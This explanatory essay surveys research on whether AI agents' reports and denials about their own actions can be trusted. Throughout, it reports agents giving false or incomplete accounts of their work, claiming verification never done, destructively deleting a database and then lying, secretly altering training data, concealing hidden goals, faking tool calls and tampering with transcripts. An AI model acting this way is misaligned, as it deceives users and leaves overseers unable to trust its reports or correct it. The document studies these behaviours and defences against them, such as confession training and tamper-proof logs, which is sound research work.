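An agent might report falsely because it no longer has access to information about what it did. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this by inserting the true log just before the agent wrote its report. In runs where the agent had asked for permission afterwards, this lowered the rate of false reports only from 80 to 71 per cent, so missing information explains few of them. The researchers call the rest knowing misreports, but an agent can also fail to use a log it has been given.

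AI agents may omit a problem from their reports or deny it, and both can happen in the same setting. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted code that an agent could set off while doing ordinary work. Agents set it off in 62 trials but mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent had at some point written something that showed awareness of a risk, so many of the reports that didn't mention the problem left out something the agent had already noticed.

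Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and checked their final reports against the records. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. This seems to conflict with the unexplained admissions in *Inter-Agent Influence*, but the agents there were asked whether they had ever said anything they believed false, so they had to search a whole conversation for an example. A coding agent that says its program does not work is reporting a definite failure.

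### What agents reported and what their records showed

In 2025 the press reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, cite this case as a reason to doubt what models say under questioning. They also cite earlier tests by Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's o1 usually kept denying a harmful action when researchers asked follow-up questions.

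More recent cases come from system cards, the safety reports developers publish about their models. In one case from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When the user challenged this, the model found that its program had been given the expected answer instead of computing it. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, lists failures from Anthropic's card for that model, including a false claim to be monitoring proposed code changes.

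| System | What it reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's system card | It had computed and verified an equation | Its program assigned the expected answer directly |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in *AgentSWE* | Its final program produced the required reports | It had never run that version of the program |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *AgentSWE* | Two tests scored zero in every round | One of them had scored 36 and 22 |
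| Claude Opus 4.8, in its system card | It was watching over proposed code changes | It was not |

Most of these statements are positive in form. An agent that says it verified an equation denies nothing explicitly, but a user will infer that no check remains. The DeepSeek example is the closest to a denial, because "scored zero in every round" means the test never scored anything else.

An AI system sometimes admits, when asked directly, what it concealed in a report. Fayyazi and colleagues describe a controlled test in which a leading model secretly put zeros in place of some of the numbers a training run was set up to use and reported "no operational errors". It disclosed the change only when questioned directly. They also quote OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release partly because of how the model "communicates back to the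 user".

An agent can also delete files without intending to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that GPT-5.6 accidentally wiped users' home directories "in a handful" of cases while trying to set up a temporary folder. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. An agent that did not notice such a mistake could honestly deny it.

We cannot estimate from cases like these how often denials are false, because we know about them only where somebody found a conflicting record or got the system to admit the truth. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) has this limitation by design, since it collects conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This is a good way to find out what kinds of false claims agents make, but it leaves out any agent that kept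 denying its mistake.

### Explaining a choice

Other studies test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic studied whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mention the hints they have used. A 2026 paper by Walden covers models that deny using them. *Lie to Me* (2026) adapts Anthropic's design for models with public weights. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They used the same wrong answer for all six kinds of hint to compare the hints fairly. If a model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, its explanation leaves out a likely cause.

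In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models normally included an expected item, such as Einstein, more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted into the model's reasoning a one-sentence instruction to leave this item out, with either a mild reason or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. With the extreme reasons, the models included the item only 8 to 26 per cent of the time.

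The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" The models disclosed an extreme reason in 1 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and a mild one in 14 to 71 per cent. They usually gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting to represent a range of fields.

This is weaker evidence about denials than it may seem, because a model that gives a different reason has left out the inserted one without being asked whether it affected the answer. Hao and colleagues also found that internal directions associated with deception became active during these explanations, but earlier work on probes gives reason to doubt that such directions are active only during deception. Users should still be wary of inferring from a model's stated reason that it had no other. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, likewise concludes that reading a model's reasoning is not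 enough to catch hidden influences.

### Predicting its own conduct

"I would never delete your files" is a prediction, and it needs separate evidence from "I did not delete your files". *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such predictions on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. It used twelve model entries, counting three leading models twice, once with reasoning and once without.

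In one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They also described the situation to the model, asked it to predict its own rate for each subject, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the actual rates, and 0 would mean that they were no guide to them. One Llama model predicted that it would never give way in any subject, so its predictions could not distinguish between subjects.

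| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its report about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | +0.35 |
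| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

A model's statements about itself were therefore no better a guide to its behaviour than its statements about AI agents in general. They were also biased, since on evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent in the same situation. Larger models did not do detectably better, although the results do not rule out a small improvement.

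These findings do not show that agents misreport what they have already done. An agent with a record of its past actions can check that record, but it cannot look up what it will do in the future. An agent that has lost its record may have to rely mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. If so, we should expect its denials about the past to have the same weakness, though Blandfort and Pawar did not test this.

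### Training systems to admit what they did

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make admissions more likely. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered a user, the researchers asked it for a separate report, called a confession, on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty. An admission could not reduce the reward for the original answer, so training gave the model no incentive to protect that reward by hiding a violation.

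OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reported a "false negative" rate of 4.4 per cent. This is easy to mistake for a false-denial rate. It is the probability that the model broke its instructions *and* did not confess, averaged across the evaluations. The false-denial rate is the probability that it did not confess *given* that it broke them:

- P(*D* | *V*) = P(*V* and *D*) / P(*V*)

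If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, the published average of 4.4 per cent would mean that it falsely denied 8.8 per cent of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it would have falsely denied 44 per cent. Without knowing how often the model broke its instructions, a user cannot work out from the average how much to trust a confession that reports nothing wrong. According to OpenAI, most of the failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

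*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a judge can look for a specific fault when a model admits to it, but checking a model's claim that everything is fine is as hard as checking its original answer. Confession training may therefore work less well for denials such as "I did nothing wrong" than for admissions, especially once models can predict which false statements a judge will miss.

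Li and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then tested it on four unrelated tasks in which they gave it a goal, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and told it to keep that goal secret. In control runs, it had no secret goal.

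They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of models with a hidden goal that admit it:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before training, the score was 0. The model denied having a hidden goal whether or not it had one, so its denials were worthless as evidence. After training, the score was 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden goal in no more than 1 per cent of control runs. The assumption that 99 per cent of innocent systems deny was therefore about right for this narrow question.

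But the model was reporting what it had been told to do rather than what it had done. It admitted to the hidden goal whether or not it had achieved that goal. It might do less well if asked about a particular action, which it would have to find among the many steps of a long task.

In another experiment, the researchers used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When they trained it to admit errors based on the correct answers, which contradicted what it believed, it mostly stopped admitting to hidden goals in the later tests. When they trained it based on its own mistaken beliefs instead, much of the effect returned. The method seems to make a model more willing to report what it believes, so it would not help with an agent that sincerely believes it never deleted the file.

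### What makes a denial stronger

A user can rely less on an agent's word if someone other than the agent can inspect a state of the world that rules out the action. For a deletion, that state is the file's existence throughout the task. Inspecting the file only at the end is weaker evidence. For example, Ghosh's study originally stated that no cheating model had edited a test. This was true of the final files, but the log of actions showed that a model had changed a test, run it and then restored it. Similarly, agents in the study of planted code sometimes deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown that the code had run.

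A complete record that the agent cannot edit also covers actions that leave no such state, such as reading a file. In Ghosh's experiments, a program outside the agent's reach signed an entry for every command, so that any later alteration would be detected. The record needs to be independent of the agent because agents sometimes interfere with their own records. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR found faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

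A protected record can still be incomplete. In one of Ghosh's runs, a command caused an attempt to connect to the network that appeared only in a separate operating-system counter. A user who had only the list of commands could have concluded that no attempt occurred. Ghosh also acknowledges that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the signing keys.

Someone must still interpret the record. Fixed rules applied to Ghosh's records caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while an AI judge that read the same records caught all 55. But the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models under test, so it might share some of their blind spots. In a later test, it missed the network attempt that the counter had detected. If a record is complete and someone reads it correctly, the agent's denial adds nothing. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model that read another model's behavioural history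 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same history.

Specific questions leave an agent less room to answer truthfully and still mislead. For example, the question "Did you, or any agent you started, delete or overwrite anything in this folder after 10:00?" specifies whom "you" includes, which actions count and what period the answer covers. Li and colleagues found that models answered more honestly when choosing between full statements than when asked open questions such as "What is your secret objective?" Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked worst, partly because some of the hidden goals were undesirable without being clearly harmful.

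However, a specific question covers only what the user has thought to ask about. An agent that truthfully denies deleting anything may have emailed the folder to a stranger. Ghosh's broad request for anything the user should know revealed an exception in the code that few users would have asked about. It therefore makes sense to ask for a general report first, then ask specifically about the actions that would matter most. Neither kind of question helps if the agent's record omits the action.

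Finally, researchers can measure the false-denial rate on cases where they already know what happened. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) collected settings in which models lie and used them to test ways of making models honest. For reports of actions, the experiment in which an agent deletes a file in half of its runs would give such a rate. Researchers would also need the runs in which the agent did not delete the file, because a system that always admits to deleting it has a false-denial rate of zero even though its answers carry no information.

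A false-denial rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 per cent of Ghosh's impossible tasks without any special warning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, which also gave agents tests that contradicted their instructions, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238. Sonnet's cheating rate differed this much between two sets of programming tasks, so its false-denial rate may differ too. Violations that researchers know about may also be easier to notice, and so to admit, than those that matter most to a user.

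It is hard to establish that a system's false-denial rate is low. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, a developer would need about 300 known violations with no false denials. The developer would then need to repeat the test for other kinds of action, and again after any retraining that might have changed how the system reports its actions.
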